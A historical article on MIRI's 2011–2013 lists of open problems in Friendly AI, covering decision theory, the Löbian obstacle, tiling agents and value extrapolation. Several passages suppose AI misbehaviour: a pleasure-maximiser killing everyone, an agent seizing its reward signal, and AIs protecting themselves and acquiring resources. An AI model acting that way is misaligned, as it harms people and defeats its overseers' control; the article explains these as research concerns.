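# MIRI's early lists of open problems in Friendly AI and its first research workshops, 2011–2013

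## Why MIRI wanted a list of open problems

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of artificial intelligence more capable than people. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until early 2013. Between 2011 and 2013 its staff tried to list the technical problems that would have to be solved before such an AI could be safe, and to find mathematicians to work on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky presented a list in a talk in 2011, Luke Muehlhauser published a longer one in 2012, and from late 2012 MIRI held research workshops on some of the problems.

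Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to MIRI's *Strategic Plan* (2011). For its first four years, he was the only person working there. It grew from 2004, but Muehlhauser recalled in MIRI's *2013 in Review* that most of its effort from 2006 until early 2013 went into outreach. It ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that drew about 1,000 people, and Less Wrong, a group blog on rationality that had grown out of Yudkowsky's essays.

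In September 2011 MIRI had eight full-time staff, at a cost of $368,000 a year, as Muehlhauser explained in MIRI's *Interview with New MIRI Research Fellow Luke Muehlhauser* (2011). Four were research fellows: Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman. Yudkowsky, who knew the technical problems best, was busy turning his essays into books on rationality. Muehlhauser had studied psychology and was mostly self-taught in other subjects. He arrived as an intern in April 2011, joined the staff in September and became executive director in November, which left the research team one person short.

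### What "Friendly AI" meant

"Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's name for a smarter-than-human AI whose goals are good for people and remain so as it changes itself. He had set out the idea at book length in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). MIRI's staff thought the goals themselves had to be right, because they expected a machine much cleverer than its makers to find a way round any rule imposed from outside, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, that stood between it and its goals. Muehlhauser's example was a machine instructed to maximise pleasure. It might do exactly what its programmers asked by killing everyone, turning most of the Earth into computers, and using them to run huge numbers of small digital minds through the single most pleasant experience, over and over.

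The usual way to express such goals is a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For each action, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by the probability that the action leads to it, then adds up the results. This total is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. A machine whose utility function counts only clean cups will prefer eleven clean cups in a flooded kitchen to ten in a dry one.

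Choosing the function was one half of the Friendly AI problem. Muehlhauser conceded that human brains do not seem to contain a coherent set of preferences that an engineer could copy, and that what people want depends on what they know. He therefore expected to need some method of value extrapolation, which means working out what people would want if they knew more and had reasoned longer. The other half was keeping the function unchanged while the machine rewrote its own program. Yudkowsky argued on his website that a capable mind would tend to do this unprompted. In his example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. The example is an analogy, not a proof, and Yudkowsky's stated aim was to develop a formal theory of the problem.

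Muehlhauser favored formal problems because he thought a safe AI would need a decision mechanism that people could test mathematically, and so would probably run on explicit decision theory rather than "relatively opaque" neural networks. Much of MIRI's choice of problems depended on that premise. It was also why MIRI told programmers who offered to help in 2011 that it needed mathematicians. Today's leading AI systems, however, are neural networks.

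### The question newcomers asked

Mathematicians want to see the problem first. Muehlhauser wrote in *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (2012) that people newly persuaded that Friendly AI mattered often immediately asked, "Okay, so what's the technical research agenda?" He admitted that MIRI had not yet explained much of it. He had first suggested a document to fill the gap in spring 2011, while still an intern.

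People were already asking for such a list around the end of 2010, when someone asked in a Less Wrong discussion, *Friendly AI Research and Taskification*, whether anyone had broken Friendly AI into tasks. He or she doubted that the research was worth much until somebody had. A member of MIRI's visiting fellows programme, speaking mostly for himself, answered that he and others had lists of hundreds of sub-problems. They didn't know which ones needed solving, or whether they had phrased them correctly, and for the time being they preferred to work quietly. A former fellow recalled urging his colleagues to do this kind of work and mostly being told that they should leave all thinking about Friendliness to Yudkowsky.

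In April 2011, MIRI's web page *Research Areas* already had an entry on "reflective decision theory", meaning a theory of choice for systems that rewrite their own code, and another on the conditions under which an AI's goals survive its changes to itself. Both problems recur in the later lists. But each got only a paragraph, in a programme of eight research areas that also covered a simulated 3D world for testing AIs, provably correct operating systems and a parser for the constructed language Lojban. A mathematician could learn from the page what interested MIRI, but little about where to start or what would count as a solution.

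The Less Wrong post *Open Problems* argued for a better list by citing two precedents. Einstein had read Henri Poincaré's statement of three unsolved problems in physics before his 1905 papers, and David Hilbert's 23 problems had occupied mathematicians for a century. *Open Problems* called for a similar list for Friendly AI that would define each problem "with some precision", explain its links to the others, and point to existing work. One commenter objected that the Manhattan Project would never have published a list of questions whose answers would let someone build a nuclear weapon. The post's author replied that he would publish only definitions that reduced the danger, and admitted that he had no fuller answer yet.

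Muehlhauser took much the same position in 2012. He compared part of the agenda to the DNA sequence of an engineered supervirus, which nobody should release, and thought the rest was safe to explain. Any public list would therefore be incomplete, and outsiders would be unable to tell what was missing. Still, MIRI had adopted the goal of a list as official policy by August 2011, when it made clarifying the open problems the first step of the first strategy in its plan.

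### The complaint about rigour

A clear list might also improve MIRI's poor reputation. In early 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, told MIRI's staff that he agreed with many of their most controversial views about AI, but found little in their record impressive and saw few publications outside philosophy. They answered that they had changed direction several times, and that publishing general advances in AI could speed up the development of dangerous AI. Karnofsky was unconvinced. He thought that if they had rare insights, they should be able to turn some into harmless products such as translation software.

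Dario Amodei, who later led the AI company Anthropic, had a more basic doubt. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) recorded, the MIRI donor Jaan Tallinn likened the work to defusing a bomb, and Amodei wondered whether that whole view, with its "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI, was "completely off". Better proofs would not settle that doubt, but precise problems might at least have given the two sides something definite to disagree about.

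The sharpest exchange came in November 2011, when Muehlhauser, the new executive director, invited questions from Less Wrong's readers in *Q&A with new Executive Director of Singularity Institute* (2011). A user called quartz asked what he would do about MIRI's "perceived and actual lack of rigor", and asserted that essentially no academics believed it did high-quality research. Yudkowsky had recently said that most of what one needs to know to build Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of general AI. If so, quartz argued, researchers in AI and machine learning should be able to recognise good work from MIRI, and they were not doing so.

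Shulman replied that some academics did rate the work. The philosopher David Chalmers had called MIRI's decision theory a major advance, though he was frustrated that MIRI had not done more to communicate it to academic specialists. Nick Bostrom, Stephen Omohundro and a few others had said that MIRI's work helped their own. Shulman granted that these people were a minority and that nobody on MIRI's staff had a PhD. Yudkowsky had done most of the technical work on AI, with some help from Marcello Herreshoff, but he had spent the past several years on blogs and a book, partly to recruit a larger team. He was also reluctant to release anything he thought relevant to building general AI. Shulman saw recruitment and secrecy as the big difficulties.

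This refutes the claim of "essentially no academics" but leaves quartz's argument largely intact. Most of the people Shulman cited were philosophers, but quartz had asked about AI researchers, who could not be impressed by work that Yudkowsky was withholding.

Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the decision theory discussions on Less Wrong, raised a different worry in the same thread. Even if MIRI one day proved a design safe, the proof might contain a mistake or rest on a bad definition of "safe". Cryptographers still make both kinds of error after decades of practice, and Dai expected Friendliness to be harder to define than security.

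Another reader, XiXiDu, asked what MIRI would tell someone as able as the mathematician Terence Tao to do if he offered to work for free. Muehlhauser answered that December in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011) by reading out some questions from his September interview and recommending Yudkowsky's recent talk. He said he would have liked to give full technical explanations, but MIRI was short of researchers and money. He guessed that the conceptual work was already done for 30 to 40 unwritten papers.

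In the comments under the video, a reader asked where the progress was. Muehlhauser agreed that MIRI had to publish more, and said the delay was partly because nobody had yet clearly summarised even the basics. Another reader said the sub-problems were too vague for even the best researcher in the world to make progress on. Muehlhauser agreed that a one-paragraph list was unsatisfactory, but denied that the problems were hopelessly vague and named several recent papers on one of them.

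### Work from before the lists

Muehlhauser read out questions about how an agent can decide well when it can edit its own decision procedure, how it can keep the same utility function when its picture of the world changes, and how it can care about the world and not merely about its reward signal. He also asked how one might extend Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, and then approximate it on a real computer. Several of these questions already had a history inside MIRI, recorded mainly in Muehlhauser's review of 2013, an insider's account written after the event.

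Decision theory had the longest record of public discussion. It is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. One of its standard puzzles is Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor sets out a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. The opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor foresaw that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the player would take both. Under causal decision theory, which rates an act by what it brings about, the player should take both boxes, because the money is already in place and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. The player should take only the opaque box under evidential decision theory, which rates an act by what it indicates. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both.

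The puzzle matters more in practice for software than for people, because one program can read or run a copy of another. It also matters for self-modification. According to *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, a later MIRI research overview, an agent that starts out with causal decision theory will regret it and switch to something else if it can. Its designers therefore cannot count on it to keep the theory they gave it.

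By about 2005 Yudkowsky had an alternative, timeless decision theory, though he did not write it up in much detail until 2009 and 2010. An agent that follows it reasons as if it were determining the output of the same computation the predictor ran to foresee its choice, so it takes only one box. In March 2010 MIRI held a workshop on the subject with Yudkowsky, Dai, Salamon, Stuart Armstrong, Gary Drescher and about a dozen others who came for part of it. A mailing list grew out of the workshop. According to Muehlhauser, much of the later progress on theories of this type was made there, mostly by people MIRI did not employ.

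Timeless decision theory leads directly to another of the problems, logical uncertainty. While the agent is deliberating, it does not know what its own computation will output, although the answer is already logically determined. Similarly, someone who has not calculated the millionth decimal of pi might reasonably give each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth, even though only one of them is possible. Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it requires a probability of 1 for anything that follows by logic alone. In the September interview, Muehlhauser called logical uncertainty one of the remaining fundamental problems in decision theory.

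Yudkowsky had been thinking about self-modification in private for years. From 2003 to 2009 he worked on the design of a Friendly AI that chooses actions by their consequences, some of the time with Herreshoff, and in the summer of 2006 with Peter de Blanc and Nick Hay as well. In the summer of 2009 he and Herreshoff returned to a difficulty that comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. For any statement S, if a formal theory of arithmetic can prove "if S is provable in this theory, then S is true", it can also prove S. For example, a consistent theory cannot prove that 0 = 1, so it also cannot prove that 0 = 1 would be true if it had a proof. An AI that acts only on what it can prove therefore has trouble trusting a successor that uses the same proof system, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

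Two other researchers had published on the remaining questions. De Blanc's first paper, from 2009, drew on Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. Each program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and the method predicts what comes next by adding up the weights of the programs behind each possible continuation. After 010101 it favours another 0, because "repeat 01" is a very short program. No computer can carry it out exactly, since no general procedure can determine which programs would ever produce the data. De Blanc considered an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis in this way and whose utility function has no upper limit. He proved that, under some further assumptions, the agent's expected utilities are undefined, because ever less likely hypotheses involve payoffs that grow faster than their probabilities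 shrink. His 2011 paper dealt with "ontological crises", which occur, for example, when an agent whose goals are defined in terms of chairs adopts a physics that contains only particles. The same year, Daniel Dewey, a MIRI research associate, pointed out that an agent built to maximise a reward signal has reason to seize control of the signal, and he proposed agents that learn their utility function from evidence.

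Those were the only three papers from before 2013 that Muehlhauser counted as even somewhat technical. He also judged that Yudkowsky alone, including his private work, had made far more progress between 2000 and 2012 than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013, though nobody outside MIRI could check this. By his account, the private work had produced early versions of many of the problems that MIRI described in 2013, and at the start of 2014 Yudkowsky had still not written up some of them.

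## The lists of 2011 and 2012

Yudkowsky presented some of these problems to a general audience in a 2011 talk, "Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence", at that year's Singularity Summit in New York. The two-day conference had about 25 speakers, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. They included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ken Jennings, the quiz champion who had lost to IBM's Watson computer. Muehlhauser later posted the list of problems and the slides on Less Wrong. Readers there quoted five problems word for word, but the record of the rest is incomplete.

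One problem was to extend Solomonoff induction to "anthropic reasoning and higher-order logic". Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as a particular observer. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a machine makes one copy of a person or a thousand, each in an identical room. A copy who wakes up could give each result a probability of one half, or count the possible observers and give the thousand-copy result a probability of 1,000/1,001. Solomonoff induction predicts a single stream of data and does not specify how to count the observers who might be receiving it.

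The mention of higher-order logic relates to another item, "making hypercomputation conceivable". A hypercomputer is a hypothetical machine that does what no computer program can, such as working out for every program whether it will ever stop. Solomonoff induction considers only computer programs as explanations, so an agent relying on it could never conclude that it had found a hypercomputer, however many right answers the machine gave. Higher-order logic allows statements about all properties of numbers as well as about all numbers, and Yudkowsky hoped that a version of induction based on it could take such machines into account.

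He also wanted a theory of logical uncertainty for agents with limited time, such as a chess program with ten seconds to move, and he wanted to "better formalize" the hybrid of causal and mathematical inference that timeless decision theory needs. For example, if two calculators in different cities work out the same sum, anyone who reads one display learns what the other will show, although neither affects the other. An agent has to combine this connection with ordinary causes, such as a flat battery in one of the calculators. Newcomb's predictor and the player have a similar connection.

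The last of the five was how to get a utility function from a "psychologically realistic detailed model" of how a person decides. People sometimes choose in circles, taking tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. No utility function fits those choices, because tea would need a higher value than itself, so somebody has to decide which of the choices was a mistake.

Only this last problem is about human values. The other four would arise for any very capable agent, which fits Yudkowsky's claim in the talk that Friendly AI mostly requires a rigorous understanding of general AI.

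### Muehlhauser's list

Muehlhauser first posted a draft on Less Wrong, *open problems related to the singularity draft 1*, which drew on notes by Yudkowsky, Shulman and Bostrom. By early January 2012 he had published the full version, *So You Want to Save the World*. It contains 29 questions: ten about safe AI architectures, seven about safe goals and twelve about strategy.

Muehlhauser put three caveats before the list. First, stating a problem precisely is part of the work, as it had been for Claude Shannon, who turned the vague notion of information into a measurable quantity. Second, Muehlhauser did not know which problems people had to solve themselves and which they could leave to a successful Friendly AI, or even whether Friendly AI was a coherent idea. Third, he was unsure that research should come first. He suggested that it might be better to spend the first seven of ten years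 raising money and improving people's reasoning, and only then hire more and better researchers. He called the list a "first step" and expected many of the entries to break up into dozens of smaller problems.

Under architectures, he asked whether a safe AI must have a utility function that people can inspect. He also asked whether people could keep a superhuman AI confined, perhaps as an "oracle" that only answers questions, and whether Omohundro was right that highly capable AIs would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources whatever their final goals. Another question was how to give an agent goals about the outside world instead of a reward to maximise. One reason for wanting this was Dewey's worry that an agent might seize control of its reward signal. Muehlhauser and Louie Helm gave another in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They wrote that an agent that only maximises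 reward may never become superintelligent, because it has no model of itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware.

The questions on goals are mostly philosophical. One is how to compare outcomes in an infinite universe. If there are infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones, making one more person happy changes neither total. Another is whether an AI could work out what is morally right and do that, without extrapolating human wishes. The strategy questions mattered to MIRI but were not mathematical problems. They range from forecasting technology and preventing an arms race to fundraising and dealing with governments.

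The draft also had 29 questions, though not exactly the same ones. Muehlhauser added one about normative uncertainty (not knowing which moral theory is correct), because people might have to build a Friendly AI before settling that question. He dropped a question about which kinds of minds have value, and made anthropic reasoning part of the question about priors. The bigger change was that most one-line questions became paragraphs with references. Four of Yudkowsky's five quoted problems are also in the published list, two of them within the entry on priors. The fifth, the hybrid of causal and mathematical inference, has no entry of its own.

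Neither version includes Pascal's mugging, which a reader of the draft brought up. In this puzzle, a stranger asks for a few dollars and promises an astronomically large reward in return. A very short program can define a very large number, so an agent using Solomonoff induction may not find the promise improbable enough to offset its size. De Blanc's 2009 proof concerned the same difficulty. Another reader answered that the difficulty arises only if utility has no upper limit, and described an agent that rates every possible future as either 0 or 1. Such an agent could ignore the stranger. But the same reader admitted that it would also stake everything on a 10⁻⁹⁹ chance of a future rated 1, because it would rate the others equally.

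Later in 2012, Muehlhauser conceded in *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* that his list mapped out "some broad categories of research questions" but did not explain the technical agenda.

### Four of the problems

**Reflective decision theory.** An agent about to change how it makes decisions needs some assurance that the new method will serve its goals at least as well as the old one. Muehlhauser cited Yudkowsky's argument, probably from the Summit talk, that existing decision theories fail here because of Löb's theorem.

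An agent that acts only if it can prove, in some formal theory, that the action is good might consider building a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check in advance everything the successor will do. It could try to reason that the successor will do only what the theory proves to be good, that whatever the theory proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be good. But Löb's theorem prevents the agent from proving the second of these claims.

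The agent could give its successor a slightly weaker theory, which the agent can show to be trustworthy using its own. The successor would then have to give the next agent a still weaker one. A commenter on the 2012 list pointed out that an agent starting with n layers of this kind of trust would have none left after n rewrites.

**Ontological shifts.** A utility function refers to things in the agent's picture of the world, and that picture can turn out to be wrong. Suppose an agent was built in the 1780s, when many chemists believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and its goal was to put as much caloric as possible into a tank of water. If it then discovered that caloric does not exist and that heat is the motion of molecules, it could decide that it had really wanted either a high temperature or a large total amount of molecular energy. These are different goals, because a lukewarm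 bath holds more of that energy than a cup of boiling tea. The original goal does not determine which translation is right. Muehlhauser thought de Blanc's 2011 paper pointed towards some possible solutions that needed more development.

**The ideal prior.** A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with before it has any evidence. Muehlhauser thought Solomonoff induction might be the best formal account of learning from evidence so far, but he thought it had to deal with anthropic reasoning and might need a version in second-order logic to cover hypotheses involving hypercomputers and even time machines. Researchers would also have to find an approximation that a real computer could run.

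In the draft he had guessed that the ideal prior would also be "non-Cartesian". A commenter traced this to Yudkowsky's complaint about AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter based on Solomonoff induction. AIXI models its environment as separate from itself, so it cannot represent that its own computer is part of the world and that somebody could smash it. The published entry does not mention this defect, but MIRI later made it a separate problem, called naturalized induction.

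Several of Muehlhauser's questions concerned value extrapolation. Economists and computer scientists had methods for inferring people's preferences, but had applied them only to narrow ranges of choices, for instance to build a particular piece of decision-support software. Even a complete record of what someone wants now would not show what that person would want with more knowledge and more time to think.

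Philosophers had long discussed the idea that what is good for a person is what they would want if fully informed. By Muehlhauser's account, they had mainly shown that certain versions fail, and nobody had a procedure that might plausibly work. Even "fully informed" is hard to define. Someone choosing between life in a closed religious community and life in a city might want to know what each is like from the inside. But part of the experience of the first life is never having lived the second, so perhaps nobody could know both.

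Muehlhauser suggested that the best path might be to copy some people's brains into computers, where the copies could think the question through at high speed. He warned that the research needed to copy a brain might first produce an unsafe AI modelled on one. Copying brains would also leave open whose values to extrapolate. The choice would matter less if everyone's values converged with enough knowledge and reflection, but he thought it far from clear that they would.

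### The 5-and-10 problem

Muehlhauser also wrote that timeless decision theory still had bugs, and gave the "5-and-10 problem" as an example. He linked to a description by Drescher that did not use the example the problem is named after. When a reader asked what he meant, Muehlhauser quoted an explanation by Armstrong. He added that some people thought Drescher's was more accurate, and that somebody should write a short paper he could cite. Another commenter told him that Armstrong had described a different problem, which a recent write-up had solved in one setting.

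In this commenter's version, an agent that always maximises its money has to choose between $5 and $10. It first supposes that it takes the $5. Because it knows that it maximises money, it infers on this supposition that $5 must be more than $10. It concludes that $5 is the better choice and takes it.

The agent goes wrong because its supposition contradicts what it knows about itself. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including the claim that $5 is more than $10. People seldom have this trouble because they don't know their own decision procedure well enough to derive the contradiction, but a program that can read its own code might derive it.

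A program can fall into the trap even without making a logical error. Suppose it takes the $5 if it can prove both "if I take the $5, I get $5" and "if I take the $10, I get nothing", and otherwise takes the $10. If both statements are provable and the program finds the proof, it takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first statement is true. The second is also true, because the program does not take the $10, and logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. So if the two statements are provable, they are true. The program can prove this about itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the two statements. If it searches long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

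One commenter asked whether a way round Löb's theorem would also solve the 5-and-10 problem. The reply was "Very likely yes", but the reply on whether such a way existed was "Not yet." Someone else objected that any agent with this flaw would be considerably less intelligent than a human. Another commenter agreed that such an agent was unlikely to build interstellar spaceships, but pointed out that knowing this does not help anyone build an agent without the flaw.

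The name has remained ambiguous. Less Wrong's reference entry *5 and 10* covers two versions, the second also called "the heavy ghost problem". In the second version, the program looks for the action with the highest payoff it can prove. If it could prove that it would not take the $5, it could also prove "if I take the $5, I get a million dollars", because the condition is false, and so it would take the $5 after all.

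A mathematician who relied on Muehlhauser's reply could have spent weeks on the wrong problem. Muehlhauser seems to have understood this risk. When a reader asked whether anyone had sent the list to Judea Pearl, a leading researcher on causal reasoning, or to other academics, Muehlhauser said he planned to state the problems more precisely first.

### Whether the problems were new

Another complaint was that Yudkowsky had divided one problem into several. A reader of the 2011 list argued that an intelligent agent simply maximises utility, and that anthropic reasoning and logical uncertainty are both parts of that task. The reader warned against mistaking "one problem for three problems", and thought hypercomputation too insignificant to spend time on at that stage. The first point is correct but does little to solve either problem. An agent needs probabilities to calculate expected utility,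 and the difficulty in both cases is where to get them.

The same reader pointed out that economists already had a field for inferring utility functions from behaviour, called revealed preference theory. If a shopper buys apples when pears cost the same, an economist infers that the shopper prefers apples. The reader thought it "rather trivial" to get some kind of utility function this way. In a sense it is, since one can always write a function that gives the highest number to whatever a person did. But if someone drinks poison believing it is water, that function will imply that they wanted to be poisoned. This is presumably why Yudkowsky had asked for a model of how people decide, not just a record of their choices.

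Muehlhauser accepted part of the criticism. The 2012 list refers to existing work on choice modelling and preference elicitation, though he thought both were too narrow for the purpose. When a reader of the draft suggested that academics might work on the problems already in their fields, such as reflective decision theory, someone, probably Muehlhauser, replied "Yes exactly" and gave value extrapolation as another example.

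In MIRI's review of 2013, he went further and wrote that he had found earlier related work for every open problem Yudkowsky had described. John Rawls had written about a form of value extrapolation in 1971. Anatol Rapoport had discussed in 1966 how rational agents might cooperate with others like themselves, and Jürgen Schmidhuber had been publishing since 2003 on programs that rewrite their own code safely. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had begun in 2011 to study agents that are part of the world they predict.

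This shows that the critics were largely right about novelty. But Muehlhauser also thought that none of the earlier work had produced a good solution by MIRI's standards. He concluded that researchers could present much of Friendly AI as ordinary logic, economics or computer science, often without mentioning Friendly AI and sometimes without mentioning AI at all. Still, he doubted that existing fields would solve the problems alone. In his experience, people could work all day on something very close to what MIRI wanted and produce nothing useful to it, because they were trying to solve the problem for a mathematics journal. If so, outsiders needed to know exactly what the existing work had missed, and the 2012 list seldom gave them more than a sentence on that.

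## From a line on a list to a stated problem

Muehlhauser wanted to explain the problems properly in a single document called "Open Problems in Friendly AI". In his *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*, he named five and said there were several more. Two were to develop new versions of Solomonoff induction, one in second-order logic and one "non-Cartesian", for an agent that treats itself as part of the world. The other three were to derive utility functions from realistic models of how people decide, to formalise value extrapolation, and to model the economics of self-improving systems, including how fast they would improve. Neither the Löbian obstacle nor decision theory was among the five, although MIRI later wrote up both.

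His model was Hutter's paper *Open Problems in Universal Induction and Intelligence*, which collects unsolved questions about Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Yudkowsky would spend a month writing posts on the Friendly AI problems for Less Wrong. A team of about ten would then take several months to rewrite them in academic form, and MIRI would publish the result, possibly in a journal. Muehlhauser estimated that the project would take 150 hours of his own time, two months of Yudkowsky's and $40,000 for other researchers and outside experts.

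Commenters immediately questioned two of the five problems. They suggested that the second-order version of Solomonoff induction might be the wrong problem, and that updateless decision theory, which Dai developed and which is related to timeless decision theory, might already handle the non-Cartesian one. When somebody asked which academic community the document was for, Muehlhauser replied that it didn't matter much, because MIRI would email it to people who were already interested.

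### What to keep secret

Muehlhauser also repeated that much of the agenda should stay secret. One reader answered, "I'm uncomfortable with this," and asked whether MIRI had since changed its policy and could prove it by pointing to something it used to withhold, and whether donors could support a similar organisation that withheld less. Another commenter had the opposite worry, arguing that existing AI was safe because nobody knew how to give it goals about the real world, so solving that problem would bring the disaster closer.

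A strategy conversation in October 2013, transcribed in MIRI (2014), made MIRI's reasons clearer. Muehlhauser said somebody could use knowledge about Friendly AI to build a general AI. Yudkowsky expected only 10% of the work to be about getting the goals right, and the other 90% about building the rest of the AI so that those goals survived self-improvement. If he was right, a complete agenda for Friendly AI would largely be an agenda for building powerful AI. Karnofsky was less worried about working in the open. He expected people to become careful once they recognised a technology as dangerous, and suggested checking this against historical cases.

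The problems MIRI did publish gave little away, since most of them concerned idealised agents that nobody could run.

### What appeared instead

MIRI never produced the single document. In 2013 Yudkowsky began a numbered series of open problems. In the first, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), he asked how much a machine gains when it uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, rather than how to design a safe AI. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

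For a self-improving AI, a figure below 1 would mean that each improvement makes the next one harder to find, until progress stalls. A figure slightly above 1 might produce something like ordinary economic growth, and with a figure far above 1, the AI could surpass people very quickly. Yudkowsky wanted the people who held these views to write down growth curves that historical evidence could refute. This is a research programme, and it would be hard to say when it was finished. Muehlhauser classed it as strategy and left it out of his own count.

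That count, in MIRI's review of 2013, begins with an April 2013 paper on decision theory by Alex Altair, then a MIRI researcher. The paper was shorter and more formal than the earlier blog posts and a 117-page report on the same subject. The review then lists Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on tiling agents, the second in Yudkowsky's series, followed by a paper on robust cooperation by Patrick LaVictoire and co-authors, and finally posts on naturalized induction.

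The tiling paper was about 20,000 words long and took about two months of researchers' time. Muehlhauser had allowed Yudkowsky that much time for the entire document, and at the end of 2013 Yudkowsky was MIRI's only full-time researcher. For naturalized induction, MIRI therefore tried a method that needed less of researchers' time. Yudkowsky wrote down his thoughts in a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger and several others turned them into Less Wrong posts, the first of which appeared in December 2013. This was roughly the division of labour that Muehlhauser had proposed in 2012, but with a smaller team and no journal.

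### The Löbian obstacle and two partial remedies

A tiling agent is an agent that approves building successors much like itself, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose an agent operates the gates of a dam and must never flood the town below. It moves a gate only if it can prove, in a theory T, that the move is safe. It is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that any move that can be proved safe in T really is safe.

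That has to hold for every move, including opening all the gates during a storm. By Löb's theorem, if T could prove "if T proves that opening all the gates is safe, then it is safe", T could also prove that opening all the gates is safe, which is false. So if T proves only true things, it cannot prove in general that the moves it proves safe are safe. The agent could still try to prove for itself that each of the successor's possible moves is safe, but then it would have done the successor's work in advance and would have little reason to build the successor.

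Each successor could instead use a weaker theory than its predecessor. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic. T1 is T0 plus the assumption that everything T0 proves is true, T2 adds the same assumption about T1, and T3 adds it about T2. An agent that starts with T3 can approve a successor that uses T2, and so on down to T0, so the chain ends after three successors. Each agent can also prove less than the one before it, although the purpose of rewriting was to improve.

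Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described two partial remedies. One, the "infinite waterfall", came out of Yudkowsky's earlier private work. It is an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next is sound. The obvious definition, in which every theory is arithmetic plus the soundness of the next, leads to a contradiction. One way to avoid this is to have the sequence stop if somebody finds a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. Mathematicians do not expect anyone to find one, so the sequence should never stop. But the theories cannot prove that it never stops, and this is enough to keep them consistent.

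However, every theory in the sequence proves the false statement that set theory contains a contradiction. In a simple enough world, the agent's proofs about the dam can still be trusted. If a theory proved that the town never floods and the town flooded at step 500, the theory could also prove that it flooded then, and would contradict itself. Even so, it is uncomfortable to rely on an agent that is certain of a mathematical falsehood.

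Benja Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism" lets every agent in the chain use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol, κ, that stands for an unspecified whole number, and each agent has to prove that the town will stay dry for the next κ steps. The theory also has a rule for trusting its own proofs: if it proves a statement about κ, and κ is at least 1, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

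Suppose κ is 100. The successor will act only on a proof that the town stays dry for 100 steps after it takes over. The first agent may count on only 99 of those. It adds the one step it takes itself, which it can check directly, and has the 100 it needs. The successor can repeat the argument with its own successor, so the number stays at 100 however long the chain gets. Löb's theorem does not block this because the agent can infer only a slightly weaker version of a statement from the fact that the theory proves it. However, the agent never proves that the town will stay dry for ever.

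Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered the puzzle only partly solved. Their agents act on proofs, but a realistic agent has to weigh probabilities, and they had only a very crude extension to that case.

### Tiling without Löb's theorem

Most of the recent work starts from the probabilistic case. Abram Demski, who took part in a MIRI workshop in July 2013, wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* (around the end of 2024) that he had "lost interest in the Löbian approach". He thought probabilistic results could be strong enough, with solutions that looked less suspicious. He knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so.

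Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any such agent tiles. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched tiling proofs for agents that use updateless decision theory. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. If it chooses its responses to all possible situations at once, and the world rewards it only for what it does and not for how it decides, it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The paper calls this "not very satisfying", because a single big decision leaves no later decision for the agent to trust.

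A more realistic agent decides on each response separately, but then it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one of the paper's examples, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and is then told that it must choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably pressed red before, it will press red again, although green twice would have paid more. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself. The paper's first theorem about these agents assumes that such situations do not occur, and a later one uses narrower assumptions.

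Even the later theorem requires an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The follow-up paper *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this requirement for agents that learn from experience. Under certain conditions, any preference such an agent has for rewriting itself shrinks to zero on average over time. One version of the result requires the agent to keep trying all its ordinary options, so it doesn't help an agent that gets only one attempt. Demski and his co-authors say that tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before they offer significant practical advice.

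Some people still work on the proof-based problem. James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) concerns a program that accepts successors it can prove safe but fails to prove that it is safe itself. A small change to the rule restores its self-trust. Researchers on self-improving AI also still cite the Löbian obstacle, for example in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026). *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the obstacle as a limit on what a system can prove about its successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period.

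### The October 2013 conversation

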